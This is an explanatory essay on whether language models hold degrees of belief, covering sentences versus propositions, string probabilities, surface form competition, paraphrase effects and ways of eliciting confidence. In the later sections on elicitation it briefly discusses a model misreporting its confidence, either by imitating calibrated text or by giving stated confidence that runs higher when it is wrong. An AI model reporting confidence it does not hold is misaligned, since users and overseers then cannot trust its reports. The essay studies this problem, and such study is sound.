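# Do language models believe sentences? Wording-sensitive probabilities and the objects of credence

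## Credences, sentences and propositions

A credence is a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1 for how confident someone is that something is true. Philosophers and statisticians use credences to work out how evidence should change people's minds and how confidence should guide choice. Researchers have recently begun to ask whether large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also have credences. These models compute how probable each possible continuation of a text is, but it is hard to say what those probabilities measure, partly because a model may give different probabilities to a claim and its paraphrase. Whether this is a difference in belief depends on what the objects of belief are, which philosophers debated long before language models existed.

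### Degrees of belief and the rules they should follow

Huber, in *Belief and Degrees of Belief*, uses the example of Sophia, whose credence that it will be sunny in Vienna tomorrow is 0.52 and whose credence that the train will leave on time is 0.23. A credence of 1 is certainty that a claim is true, and 0 is certainty that it is false. One common way to measure Sophia's credence in sunshine is to find the highest price she would pay for a ticket worth one euro if it is sunny and nothing otherwise. If she would pay up to 52 cents, her credence is 0.52. Huber distinguishes the credence from this measurement, because Sophia's willingness to bet can change while her confidence about the weather stays the same. She might happily bet 5.2 euros against 4.8 on sunshine but refuse to bet 520,000 against 480,000, since losing could ruin her standard of living.

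On the standard view, credences should be coherent, meaning that they obey the axioms of probability. Under these axioms, no credence is below 0, and the credence that at least one of the possibilities holds is 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. It follows that the credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1.

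The best-known argument for having coherent credences concerns money. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. Going by those credences, she should accept a price of $75 for a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that pays $100 if it is false. She then spends $105 and gets back exactly $100 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Because some people hate betting, and because losing money looks more like a practical failing than a failing of belief, some philosophers prefer an argument from accuracy that Joyce published in 1998. He scored credences by their distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, and proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth in every possible case.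 In the betting example, replacing 0.75 and 0.30 with 0.725 and 0.275, which add up to 1, reduces the total squared distance from 0.1525 to about 0.1513 if the claim is true, and from 1.0525 to about 1.0513 if it is false.

Coherence is a standard for ideally rational thinkers. Real people don't meet it, as Huber points out, citing the psychologists Kahneman, Slovic and Tversky. On the usual view, people who violate the probability axioms still have credences, but incoherent ones. So incoherence in a language model's probabilities would not by itself show that the model has no credences.

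### What the numbers attach to

Sophia's 0.52 is a credence *in* something. Chalmers (2011), in *Frege's puzzle and the objects of credence*, defines the objects of credence as whatever a successful theory of credence assigns its numbers to. The two obvious candidates are sentences, which are strings of words that need interpreting before they mean anything, and propositions, which are what sentences express. Different sentences, perhaps in different languages, may express the same proposition.

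Most formal work assigns credences to propositions and models each proposition as a set of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, though in practice it need only settle the matters under discussion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* explains. Suppose the only question is how Everest and K2 compare in height. Three worlds are then enough: Everest is higher, K2 is higher, or they are the same height. The proposition that Everest is higher than K2 is the set containing only the first world. The credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in its worlds, so if the three worlds have credences of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the credence that Everest is higher is 0.90.

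Equivalent sentences therefore get equal credence without an added rule, because they express one proposition and a probability function assigns each proposition one value. "K2 is lower than Everest" is true only in the world where Everest is higher, so its credence is also 0.90. "Everest is not higher than K2" is true in the other two worlds, so its credence is 0.10. The negation of that sentence is true only in the first world, so its credence is again 0.90.

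The content of a belief is what is believed. Content is *coarse-grained* if any two sentences that are true in exactly the same possible worlds have the same content, as they do when propositions are sets of worlds. Coarse-grained content leads to *logical omniscience*. A logical truth holds in every world, so its proposition is the set of all worlds and its credence has to be 1, however long and obscure it is. No real reasoner meets this standard. In *Probability and Propositions*, Chalmers describes Smith, who has a credence of 0.5 in a very complicated logical truth and later raises it to 0.9 on strong but inconclusive evidence. Smith seems perfectly sensible, but the probability axioms rule out both credences.

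One response is to say that credences attach to sentences. Huber gives the example of Sophia, who is more confident that it will be sunny than that it will not be not sunny. Sets of worlds cannot be the objects of her beliefs, because both sentences are true in the same set of worlds and she has two levels of confidence. But he adds that the choice between sentences and propositions is "mainly cosmetic" as long as a theory still requires equal credence in logically equivalent sentences. Putting credences on sentences makes a real difference only if the theory allows different credences in equivalent sentences.

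Names also raise a problem for coarse-grained content. Mahtani (2024), in *Precis of The Objects of Credence*, imagines Tom, who has a high credence that George Orwell is a writer and a low credence that Eric Blair is a writer, because he does not know that they are the same man. On a standard account, the worlds where Orwell is a writer are exactly the worlds where Blair is, so a single set of worlds would need two different credences. Chalmers uses a version of the Jekyll and Hyde story to show the problem with assigning only one. Utterson knows that Dr Jekyll has property P, that 1 in 10 people with P have schizophrenia, and that 9 in 10 people with both P and another property, Q, have it. He then observes that Mr Hyde has Q. If "Hyde has Q" and "Jekyll has Q" express the same proposition, Utterson has learned that Jekyll has Q and should raise his credence that Jekyll has schizophrenia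 from 0.1 to 0.9. That would be absurd, because he has no evidence that Jekyll and Hyde are the same man.

A defender of coarse-grained propositions can answer that Utterson, like Smith, is ignorant of a necessary truth, and that the theory was meant only for thinkers who know all such truths. Chalmers considers this reply. It saves the theory, but the theory then no longer applies to ordinary people like Utterson, who has done nothing unreasonable.

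Content is *fine-grained*, or hyperintensional, if it can differ even between sentences that are true in exactly the same possible situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) includes a case in which wording alone seems to affect belief. Someone thinking of applying for a job may hear that she has a 40% chance of succeeding or that she has a 60% chance of failing. The two statements cannot differ in truth value, yet people are more inclined to expect a good outcome after hearing the first. It is an open question how fine-grained content should be. According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, some philosophers find sets of worlds too coarse and sentences too fine, so they choose structured propositions, which fall in between.

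### From a prompt to a next-token distribution

A language model works with tokens, items from a fixed vocabulary that may be whole words or pieces of words. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, and the model turns each one into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through many layers, and at each layer a mechanism called attention updates a token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention lets the model connect "it" with "class". The model uses the final vectors to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, then rescales the scores so that they are all positive and add up to 1. The rescaled scores are the next-token distribution, which gives the probability of each possible next token given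 all the tokens so far. After "To be or not to", most of the probability may fall on "be". To write a longer text, a program picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The network's weights come from pretraining, in which engineers repeatedly adjust them to improve next-token prediction on a corpus that often runs to trillions of words. Post-training then adjusts them further, using sample conversations and human rankings of answers.

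The model's output is a probability distribution over tokens, and it is coherent by construction, but tokens are not propositions. "Everest" and "Chomolungma" enter the network as different tokens, and no step in the design maps two sentences with the same meaning onto one object before the model computes the probabilities. A model that treats such sentences alike has learned to do so. Millière and Buckner report Keeling and Street's argument that there is an intractable "bridging problem" between token probabilities and credences in propositions, but they also warn against a quick sceptical conclusion. Training a network to predict tokens does not imply that predicting tokens is all it does.

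### Six sentences about two mountains

The following six sentences recur throughout. Each of the last five stands in a different relation to S1.

| | Sentence | Relation to S1 | Why the two agree in truth value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Everest is higher than K2 | | |
| S2 | K2 is lower than Everest | Paraphrase | The meanings of "higher" and "lower" |
| S3 | Chomolungma is higher than K2 | Another name for the same thing | Chomolungma is Everest, under its Tibetan name |
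| S4 | It is not the case that Everest is not higher than K2 | Logical equivalent | Two negations cancel out |
| S5 | L'Everest est plus haut que le K2 | Translation | The French words mean what the English words mean |
| S6 | Everest is higher than K2 and 7 × 8 = 56 | True in the same possible situations | The arithmetic could not have been false |

If possible worlds must respect the meanings of words, the identity of things with themselves and the truths of arithmetic, all six sentences are true in exactly the same worlds. On a coarse-grained view of content, they therefore express the same belief. S6 adds "7 × 8 = 56", which is true in every world and so rules out none.

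Some reasons for the agreement are much stronger than others, though. Suppose a logician builds the possibilities out of a simple formal language by marking each basic sentence true or false independently of the others. Of the five companions, only S4 is then sure to match S1, because "7 × 8 = 56" and "K2 is lower than Everest" would be separate basic sentences, each false in some of the possibilities. Even the double negation is disputed, since some logicians deny that "not not A" always implies A.

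The six sentences also do not seem equally alike to someone thinking about them. A person who has never heard the name Chomolungma can doubt S3 and be sure of S1 without confusion, much as Tom does with Orwell and Blair. A person who knows no French may have no opinion about S5 though she firmly believes what it says, which is awkward for the view that her beliefs are attached to particular strings of words. S6 differs from S1 in mentioning multiplication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on hyperintensionality makes a similar point about perception. Someone who watches Mary eat an ice cream, with John out of view, sees that Mary is eating it. She does not thereby see that Mary is eating it and that John either is or is not eating chips, although the two are logically equivalent. It is hard to find a similar excuse for treating S1 and S2 differently. Someone who understands both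 "higher" and "lower" and is still more confident of S1 than of S2 has made a mistake or has not been paying attention.

Researchers might obtain probabilities of 0.97 for S1, 0.93 for S2, 0.88 for S3, 0.90 for S4, 0.95 for S5 and 0.85 for S6 from a language model. (These figures are invented for the example.) The model may believe six different things, one for each sentence. On this view, called sentence-bound credence or sententialism, the differences break no rule unless there is one that connects the sentences. Or the model may believe one thing inconsistently, in which case the spread is a defect, as it would be in a person who quoted six prices for the same bet. A third possibility is that the numbers reflect something other than confidence that Everest is the higher mountain, such as how often people write the sentence that way. Ignorance excuses Tom, and it could excuse the model's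 lower number for S3, but only if the model lacks the information that Chomolungma is Everest. If it readily answers that they are the same mountain and still gives S3 a lower number, the gap needs some other explanation.

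## The probability of a string is not the probability that it is true

When a language model gives "Everest is higher than K2" a different number from "Chomolungma is higher than K2", the difference may come from how people usually write rather than from the model's confidence about the mountains' heights. This is easiest to see with string probability, the number that the model computes most directly. A *string* is a particular sequence of words or characters, considered apart from its meaning. Its *string probability* is the probability that the model gives to that sequence being the text that occurs.

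### Multiplying token by token

The next-token distribution covers one token at a time. The chain rule extends it to longer strings by multiplying together the probability of each token given all the tokens before it:

P(Everest is higher than K2) = P(Everest) × P(is | Everest) × P(higher | Everest is) × P(than | Everest is higher) × P(K2 | Everest is higher than)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose each word is one token and the five factors are 0.000005, 0.1, 0.02, 0.8 and 0.25. These numbers are invented, like all the probabilities for the mountain sentences below. Their product is 2 × 10⁻⁹, or two in a billion. Such products quickly become too small to handle easily, so researchers usually add the logarithms of the factors instead, which gives the logarithm of the product.

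A credence of two in a billion that Everest is higher than K2 would be near-certainty that it is not. But two in a billion is an unremarkable probability for a text to begin with those five words, because a text could begin in so many other ways. Obvious truths and obvious falsehoods both have tiny string probabilities.

### Exact coherence over texts

Probabilities built this way obey the probability axioms. The model starts with a total of 1 and splits it among all the tokens that could come first. It then splits the share that went to "Everest" among all the tokens that could come next, including a marker that ends the text, and so on. No share is negative, and each split preserves the total. As long as every text eventually ends, which a length limit guarantees, the probabilities of all complete texts add up to 1.

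The outcomes in this distribution, however, are texts, not the states of the world they describe. When a die is rolled, "the die shows two" and "the die shows an even prime" describe the same outcome, so they must have the same probability. "The die shows two" and "the die shows three" describe different outcomes, and on a loaded die their probabilities can differ by any amount. S1 ("Everest is higher than K2") and S2 ("K2 is lower than Everest") make the same claim about the mountains, so as claims they are like "two" and "even prime". But they are different strings, and no text can begin with both, so as strings they are like "two" and "three". The probability that a text begins with S1 or S2 is therefore the sum of their probabilities, whereas the credence that S1 or S2 is true is the same as the credence that S1 is true.

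For the same reason, the probabilities of a string and its negation do not have to add up to 1. A model might give 2 × 10⁻⁹ to "Everest is higher than K2" and 3 × 10⁻¹¹ to "Everest is not higher than K2". These numbers would be absurd as credences, but they are reasonable as string probabilities because nearly every text begins some other way.

String probabilities can look as if they follow the logic of the sentences when one string extends another. S6, for example, is S1 with "and 7 × 8 = 56" added. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1, so a longer text can never be more probable than its own opening. Coherent credences obey a similar rule, the conjunction rule, under which "A and B" is never more probable than either A or B alone. The string "A and B" begins with A, so string probabilities satisfy the rule for A by construction, whatever A and B mean.

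A conjunction can't be more likely to be true than its second half, but its string can be more probable. Suppose the probability that a text opens with "Everest is higher than K2" is 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the probability that "and K2 is higher than Lhotse" comes next is 10⁻³. The whole string then has a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹². Texts that open with "K2 is higher than Lhotse" might be rarer, say 5 × 10⁻¹³, because writers tend to start with the more famous mountain. In that case, the conjunction is four times as probable as its second half. This doesn't violate the probability axioms, because a text that begins with the whole conjunction contains "K2 is higher than Lhotse" later on, not at the start.

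Replacing "and" with "or" shows that the agreement in the case of A is an accident of word order. A coherent thinker is at least as confident of "Everest is higher than K2 or K2 is higher than Everest" as she is of S1, because the longer claim is true whenever S1 is. But the longer string is at most as probable as S1, and in practice it is far less probable. So a researcher who finds that conjunctions are less probable than their first halves has learned nothing about how the model handles "and".

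### Messages and wordings

Linguists faced a similar problem with grammar. In 1957 Chomsky pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is an improbable sentence but a grammatical one, so a low probability cannot by itself be a sign of bad grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give an account of what else goes into the number. They suppose that a writer has a message and then puts it into words. The probability of a string is then a sum over all the messages it might have come from:

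P(string) = sum over messages of P(message) × P(string given message)

In their full equation, the last factor splits into two cases, one in which the writer follows the rules of grammar and one in which she makes an error. They then assume, for simplicity, that each message has exactly one grammatical wording, that most sentences are grammatical, and that the error rate doesn't vary much from message to message. Further assumptions keep errors from dominating a string's probability, for example by ruling out strings that are easy slips for some far more common sentence. Under these assumptions, the probability of a grammatical sentence is approximately the probability of its message, and a sentence with one mistake has that probability multiplied by a small constant.

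How likely a message is can affect a sentence's probability more than its grammar does. Hu and colleagues note that a good model should give "He went to the store" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store", although both are grammatical, because people write about some man much more often than about someone called Cordelia. They also found that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", because people usually write about only one moon.

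Researchers tested the account on about 280,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. The probabilities of the two sentences were correlated across pairs, as they should be if both depend on a shared message, and the correlation generally weakened as the sentences became less similar in meaning. Probability alone did poorly at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when all the English sentences were pooled. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores above a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, never exceeded 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing. Yet the models gave the grammatical sentence in a matched pair the higher probability about 80% of the time. This is good evidence that string probability reflects both a sentence's message and its wording, though the researchers relied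 on another neural network to measure similarity in meaning.

The assumption that matters for belief is that each message has only one wording. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" arguably describe the same event, but to keep the mathematics simple, they count the choice of wording as part of the message, so paraphrases carry different messages. Representing a single claim that has several wordings requires dropping this assumption.

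Suppose that S1 and S3 ("Chomolungma is higher than K2") express the same message, that this message has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and that neither string comes from any other message or from an error. A writer with this message chooses the words of S1 with a probability of 2 × 10⁻³ and the words of S3 with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶, because few people writing in English use the Tibetan name. The string probabilities are therefore 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 4 × 10⁻¹², a 500-fold difference that comes entirely from the choice of words.

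The same two string probabilities also fit the original assumption, with a message for each sentence:

| | P(message) | P(string given message) | P(string) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, message shared with S3 | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| S3, message shared with S1 | 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| S1, message of its own | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| S3, message of its own | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |

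The model computes only the last column. Whether the 500-fold gap comes from the wording or the message depends on whether S1 and S3 have the same content, which philosophers were already debating. The string probabilities are equally compatible with both answers.

The message probability, even when it is known, is the probability that someone expresses the message, not a credence in it. Almost nobody writes that Everest is higher than the town hall in Ghent, although nobody doubts it, while a popular myth may turn up in thousands of texts. One could instead divide the probability of a message by the combined probability of the message and its denial. With 10⁻⁶ for the claim and 10⁻⁸ for its denial, the claim's share is about 0.99. This share measures how often people assert the claim relative to denying it. It looks much more like a credence, and the shares for claim and denial add up to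 1, but it can differ from the probability that the claim is true wherever people write falsehoods or argue at length only about what is in doubt.

### When the right answer loses to a wrong one

The effect of wording first drew wide attention through multiple-choice tests. Researchers used to test models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 by computing the probability of each listed answer as a continuation of the question and taking the highest. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that this penalises answers that can be worded in many ways. One of their questions asks what a human should use to submerge himself in water, with the options a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", a sensible answer that is not listed, and leave little for "whirlpool bath". They called this surface form competition,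 where a surface form is the exact wording of an answer.

Another of their questions asks for the most populous nation in North America. Suppose a model gives 0.20 to "United States", 0.15 to "USA", 0.10 to "America" and 0.30 to "Canada". "Canada" is the most probable single string, but the three wordings of the right answer have a total probability of 0.45. Adding the probabilities is valid only if the strings exclude one another. If the third wording were "United States of America", its probability would already be part of the 0.20 for texts that begin with "United States", and adding it would count those texts twice. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, explicitly require that no answer string in their own sums be the beginning of another.

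Summing requires a complete list of the wordings, which researchers rarely have. Holtzman and colleagues therefore proposed a correction that needs only the wording given for each answer. They divide the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a short neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:", and choose the answer with the highest ratio. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information between question and answer within the relevant kind of text. Suppose that "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 after the neutral prompt, while "puddle" has 0.004 and 0.0004. After the question, "puddle" is four times as probable as "whirlpool bath". But "whirlpool bath" is 100 times as probable after the question as after the neutral prompt, and "puddle" only 10 times, so the correction selects "whirlpool bath".

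The decomposition into messages and wordings shows why this can work. After the question, the probability of an answer string is the probability of its message given the question, times the probability of the wording given the message. After the neutral prompt, it is the probability of the message given that prompt, times the same wording factor. Dividing the first probability by the second cancels the wording factor. The cancellation is exact only if each string carries one message and the question doesn't affect the choice of words. Real questions often do affect it, since a writer answering a formal question is less likely to reply "U.S. of A."

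Once the wording cancels, the ratio that remains is the factor by which the question raised the probability of the answer, not a degree of belief. An answer that goes from 0.60 to 0.90 has a ratio of 1.5, and one that goes from 0.001 to 0.05 has a ratio of 50, so the method prefers the second answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues similarly object that an answer suited to many questions gets an artificially low score, so competition among questions for an answer replaces competition among wordings for a message. The ratio is closer to a measure of how strongly the question supports an answer than of confidence in it, and unlike a probability it can be greater than 1.

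The correction still helped a good deal in the 2021 experiments. Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, it was the best scoring method or tied for best on 62.5% to 86.7% of the datasets, depending on the model. For the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on a set of elementary science questions from 33.2% with raw probabilities to 58.0%, but lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, from 57.6% to 53.5%.

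Holtzman and colleagues also tried to remove the competition. Instead of scoring "it was 3 AM" and "it was crowded" as continuations of "The bar closed because", they scored "the bar closed" as a continuation of each. The scored string is then the same for every option, so no option is penalized for unusual wording. For one item, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 in the original order and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, but in the reversed order both gave "the bar closed" about −12. Over the whole dataset, though, the reversal raised the accuracy of raw probabilities for four of the eight models, by at most 4 percentage points, and lowered it for three, including the largest. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that competition was the main reason raw probabilities did badly. These results only modestly support that conclusion, although the reversed sentences may also have been less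 natural.

Two years later, Wiegreffe and colleagues worked out a limit on the effect of this competition. The probability left over after adding up a model's probabilities for the listed answers is the most that unlisted wordings could have taken. If the leftover is smaller than the gap between the top two answers, summing over wordings cannot change the choice. With 0.55 on "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 on "puddle", the leftover is 0.10 and the gap is 0.20, so even if every unlisted string meant "puddle", it would reach only 0.45. In the North American example, if the list contains only "United States" at 0.20 and "Canada" at 0.30, the leftover is 0.50 and the gap is 0.10, so competition could reverse the answer, and in this case it does.

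They then tested six models on three sets of multiple-choice questions, with zero to eight worked examples in the prompt and with or without the list of options. When the prompt listed the options and labelled them A, B, C and D, the models put nearly all the probability on them. If the competition were the main obstacle, accuracy should have risen with the probability on the listed answers. It did for FLAN-T5, a Google model trained to follow instructions, with a rank correlation of 1.00 on all three datasets. For OPT 30B, a Meta model trained only to predict the next token, accuracy fell as that probability rose, with a correlation as low as −0.91 on one dataset. The correction by pointwise mutual information helped whenever the prompt left out the options, but it generally hurt the strongest models when the prompt included them.

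The finding still matters for interpreting the probabilities, even though these models are old and the systems people now use for multiple-choice questions almost always see the options. The total probability on the listed answers depends mainly on whether the model has picked up the answer format, while which answer gets the most probability depends on more than that. In one comparison, adding the list of answers to a prompt raised their total probability from about 0% to 67%. Adding the question then raised that total by 2.97 percentage points on average and accuracy by 11.88 points.

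### Should paraphrases have similar probabilities?

If one claim can have many wordings with very different probabilities, it is unclear why anyone would expect paraphrases to score alike. Yet researchers who compare models across languages often rely on a similar expectation. They measure how well a model predicts the same text in, say, English and German. They reason that the meaning is constant, so any difference reflects how well the model has learned each language.

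*Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux, 2025) uses made-up numbers to show how wording can distort comparisons of perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. In the example, a Spanish sentence has a perplexity of 20, and its two English translations, "Do you know how to play chess" and "Can you play chess", have 22 and 18. Spanish looks easier to predict than English with the first translation and harder with the second.

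Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, then measured the effect. They trained small models on proceedings of the European Parliament and tested them on about 2,000 English news sentences, each with four German versions. Two versions were independent translations, and the other two were rewrites that differed from those translations as much as possible. They reasoned that if the measures tracked meaning, all four German versions should have roughly the same value. Instead, the values varied so much that for 47% to 52% of the sentences, depending on the model and the measure, the English value fell between those of the German versions. A researcher could therefore make either language look easier by choosing which German version to use. Averaging didn't solve the problem. When they ranked the German sentences from easiest to hardest and sorted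 them into four new sets, the German was on average easier than the English in one set and harder in another.

*Apples to Apples?* (2026), a reply by researchers at Georgetown University and EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, rejects the assumption that a model should give paraphrases similar probabilities, which it attributes to Poelman and de Lhoneux. It argues that paraphrases are rarely exact equivalents. "Do you know how to play chess?" is about knowing the rules, while "Can you play chess?" may also be about whether there is a board in the room or whether this is a good time for a game. Even "I threw the box to John" and "I threw John the box" may differ slightly in meaning.

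They also object that the measures in the earlier experiment are averages over tokens or characters, which depend on how the software cuts up the text. For the mountain sentences, the probability of S1 is about 28.9 bits and that of S3 about 37.9 (bits are the negative logarithm to base 2, so more bits mean less probable). If S1 has five tokens, it averages 5.8 bits per token. If the software cuts "Chomolungma" into five pieces, S3 has nine tokens and averages 4.2 bits, so it looks more predictable even though it is 500 times less probable. This happens in practice. The Georgetown and EleutherAI researchers tested BLOOM, a multilingual model with very little Russian in its training data, and found that Russian scored best of four languages on the per-token measures because the software broke it into so many pieces.

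Their ranking of English and German by whole-sentence totals stayed the same across two independent translations, and even when they picked the easier or the harder translation of each sentence. The ranking was unstable for samples of up to 100 sentences and became stable at around 500. But they left the rewrites out of this test, and they concede that including the rewrites might have put the easiest German set below the English.

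The two sides disagree less than it seems. Poelman and de Lhoneux do not claim that paraphrases ought to have similar probabilities. They say that paraphrases would have similar probabilities if the measures tracked meaning, and show that they don't. The chess example supports the same conclusion, but it leaves open the possibility that sentences with exactly the same meaning should have similar probabilities. Even those sentences need not. S1 and S2 use "higher" and "lower" with no obvious difference in meaning, and Holtzman and colleagues note that strings which differ only in capitalisation compete for probability. If writers prefer one form to another, an accurate model of text has to reproduce that preference. A stable average over 500 sentences is also no evidence about a single claim, since differences between wordings can cancel out over a large sample and still be very large in each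 sentence.

### What string probabilities can show about belief

A 500-fold gap between the string probabilities of S1 and S3 can arise even when no one has a sentence-bound credence. Suppose a geographer has perfectly coherent credences that attach to propositions. She is as sure of S3 as of S1, since she knows that they are the same claim, but she writes "Everest" 500 times as often as "Chomolungma". A model that predicted her writing perfectly would give S1 500 times the probability of S3. A writer who doubted S3 might produce a gap of the same size, so we can't use the gap to tell the two writers apart.

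A difference between the probabilities of S1 and S3 is not evidence of incoherence either, because nobody can build a Dutch book from string probabilities. A bet that a text will begin with S1 and a bet that it will begin with S3 are bets on different events, and the model's probabilities for all such events are consistent with each other.

String probabilities are more informative when the sentences compared have nearly the same wording, as in the matched pairs linguists use to test grammar. "Everest is higher than K2" and "K2 is higher than Everest" contain the same words in a different order. If a model consistently gives the true member of such pairs a higher probability, over many mountains and in sentences it is unlikely to have copied, it has learned something about which mountain is higher, or at least which one people say is higher. A preference for "He went to the store" over "Cordelia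 went to the store" shows nothing similar, because the words differ and neither sentence is more likely to be true.

Comparing how much the probabilities change could give more direct evidence of whether the model ties information to sentences. Suppose that a passage about the heights of mountains makes S1 100 times as probable as before. If the information bears on the claim under either name, S3 should also become about 100 times as probable. The rarity of the name "Chomolungma" makes no difference, because it affects S3 equally before and after. If S3's probability barely changes, the model has connected the information with only one name. But a passage about Everest usually contains the word "Everest", which makes that word more likely to recur. A fair test would need a passage that leaves the choice of name unchanged, for instance one that gives both names or neither. Even then, if S3's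 probability barely changed, the model might only lack the information that both names belong to one mountain, just as Tom doesn't know that Orwell and Blair are the same person.

After post-training, a chatbot's probabilities reflect the replies its training encouraged, not just what people tend to write. They are still probabilities of words rather than of truth. The usual way to get closer to a probability of truth is to ask the model whether the sentence is true or false and compare the probabilities of those two answers. The claim is then part of the prompt, so its wording no longer competes with its paraphrases for probability.

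## Ways of reading a degree of belief from a model

To measure how confident a model is that Everest is higher than K2, researchers have to put S1 inside a *frame*, such as a question, a set of instructions or a format for the answer. The resulting number is an *elicited probability*. Researchers get such numbers in four main ways. They compute the probability the model assigns to the answer "true", ask the model to state a probability, count how often repeated answers agree, or train a separate program to read the network's internal activity.

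### Do researchers mean it literally?

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who call a model 75% confident are literally attributing a credence to it. The phrase can't be shorthand for a token probability, they argue, because researchers attribute confidence in claims about films and history, not only in claims about which token comes next. Researchers also want more than useful numbers. A model could become calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 80% are true, by imitating a calibrated person. Researchers who want honest models regard such imitation as a kind of dishonesty, which makes sense only if the model has a confidence of its own to misreport.

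Some researchers are more careful than this. The experiments in *Martingale Score* (2025) use a second model to score the "expressed belief" in a first model's reasoning, and the paper leaves "internal belief" as an open research problem. Keeling and Street allow for such exceptions.

They claim that models plausibly have credences, but that nobody has shown it. By credences they mean real mental states that help cause behaviour, as they do in people. A model that can move around a simulated place through text commands and then describe it may have degrees of confidence about the place, or it may have picked up statistical patterns in language that are good enough for the task.

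Their claim about evidence is that the usual techniques may fail to track credences even if models have them. This has to be tested for each technique separately.

### The probability of answering "true"

After a prompt such as "Everest is higher than K2. True or false?", researchers compare the probabilities of the two answers:

elicited probability = P(True | prompt) / (P(True | prompt) + P(False | prompt))

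If, for example, a model gives "True" a probability of 0.776 and "False" 0.024, the result is 0.776 / 0.800 = 0.97. This ignores the remaining 0.20, which went to tokens such as "Yes" or "The". The result still depends on the wording of S1, because both probabilities depend on every token in the prompt.

The formula measures how likely the model is to reply "True" rather than "False". There is some reason to expect this probability to match a credence after pretraining, because pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. If, given the model's information, there is a 97% chance that the next token is "True", the model does best on average by giving "True" a probability of 0.97. Where the training texts contain accurate answers to true-or-false questions, that is also the chance that the claim is true. Post-training weakens this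 argument, because it often rewards whole replies instead of correct predictions of the next token. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Xie and colleagues in which training on sample answers tended to produce calibrated confidence and training on rewards produced overconfidence.

Keeling and Street ask for a "bridge principle", a rule for deriving credences from token probabilities, and reject three candidates. The simple principle equates the credence with the probability of "Yes", but "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm the claim. The additive principle sums over all affirmative tokens, but some probability goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so the totals for yes and no don't add up to 1. The normalised principle divides the total for yes by the combined total for yes and no, as the formula above does. It ignores "probably" and "unsure", which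 also express attitudes to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine 70% on "Yes" with 12% on "probably".

These objections matter less when the prompt requires one of two words and the model complies. If 0.01 of the probability falls outside "True" and "False", the simple and normalised results differ by at most 0.01. But compliance doesn't make the result a credence. An instruction that rules out "probably" stops the model from using the most natural word for moderate confidence.

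Their last objection applies even with better instructions. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" are equivalent questions, but a model can give "Yes" a different probability after each. Any bridge principle that uses only one prompt therefore makes an arbitrary distinction between equivalent prompts.

### A stated number

A model can also be asked to state a probability. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, had a model answer a question and then asked it to give only the probability that its guess was correct. That figure reflects a credence only if the model has one, has access to it and tends to report it accurately. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, doubt that a model introspects when asked about its beliefs, since training requires only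 a reasonable reply. A model trained on many texts in which people call themselves "90% sure" can produce the phrase without introspecting.

Keeling and Street's main objection is that software picks the reported figure partly at random, so the model might have reported a different one. This shows only that one report isn't enough. As they point out, a person's reports vary too, and if a model answers 93% to 97% in nearly all of 100 trials, 95% is a plausible estimate of its credence. The worry about imitation is more serious because repeating the question doesn't remove it.

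The method does not look much better with recent models. In the authorship task of *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, the stated confidence of five of six frontier models was either unrelated to whether the answer was correct or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed greatly and reliably between models, so stated confidence was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right. This is one unusual task, and a model may report its confidence more accurately about mountains than about an author's age.

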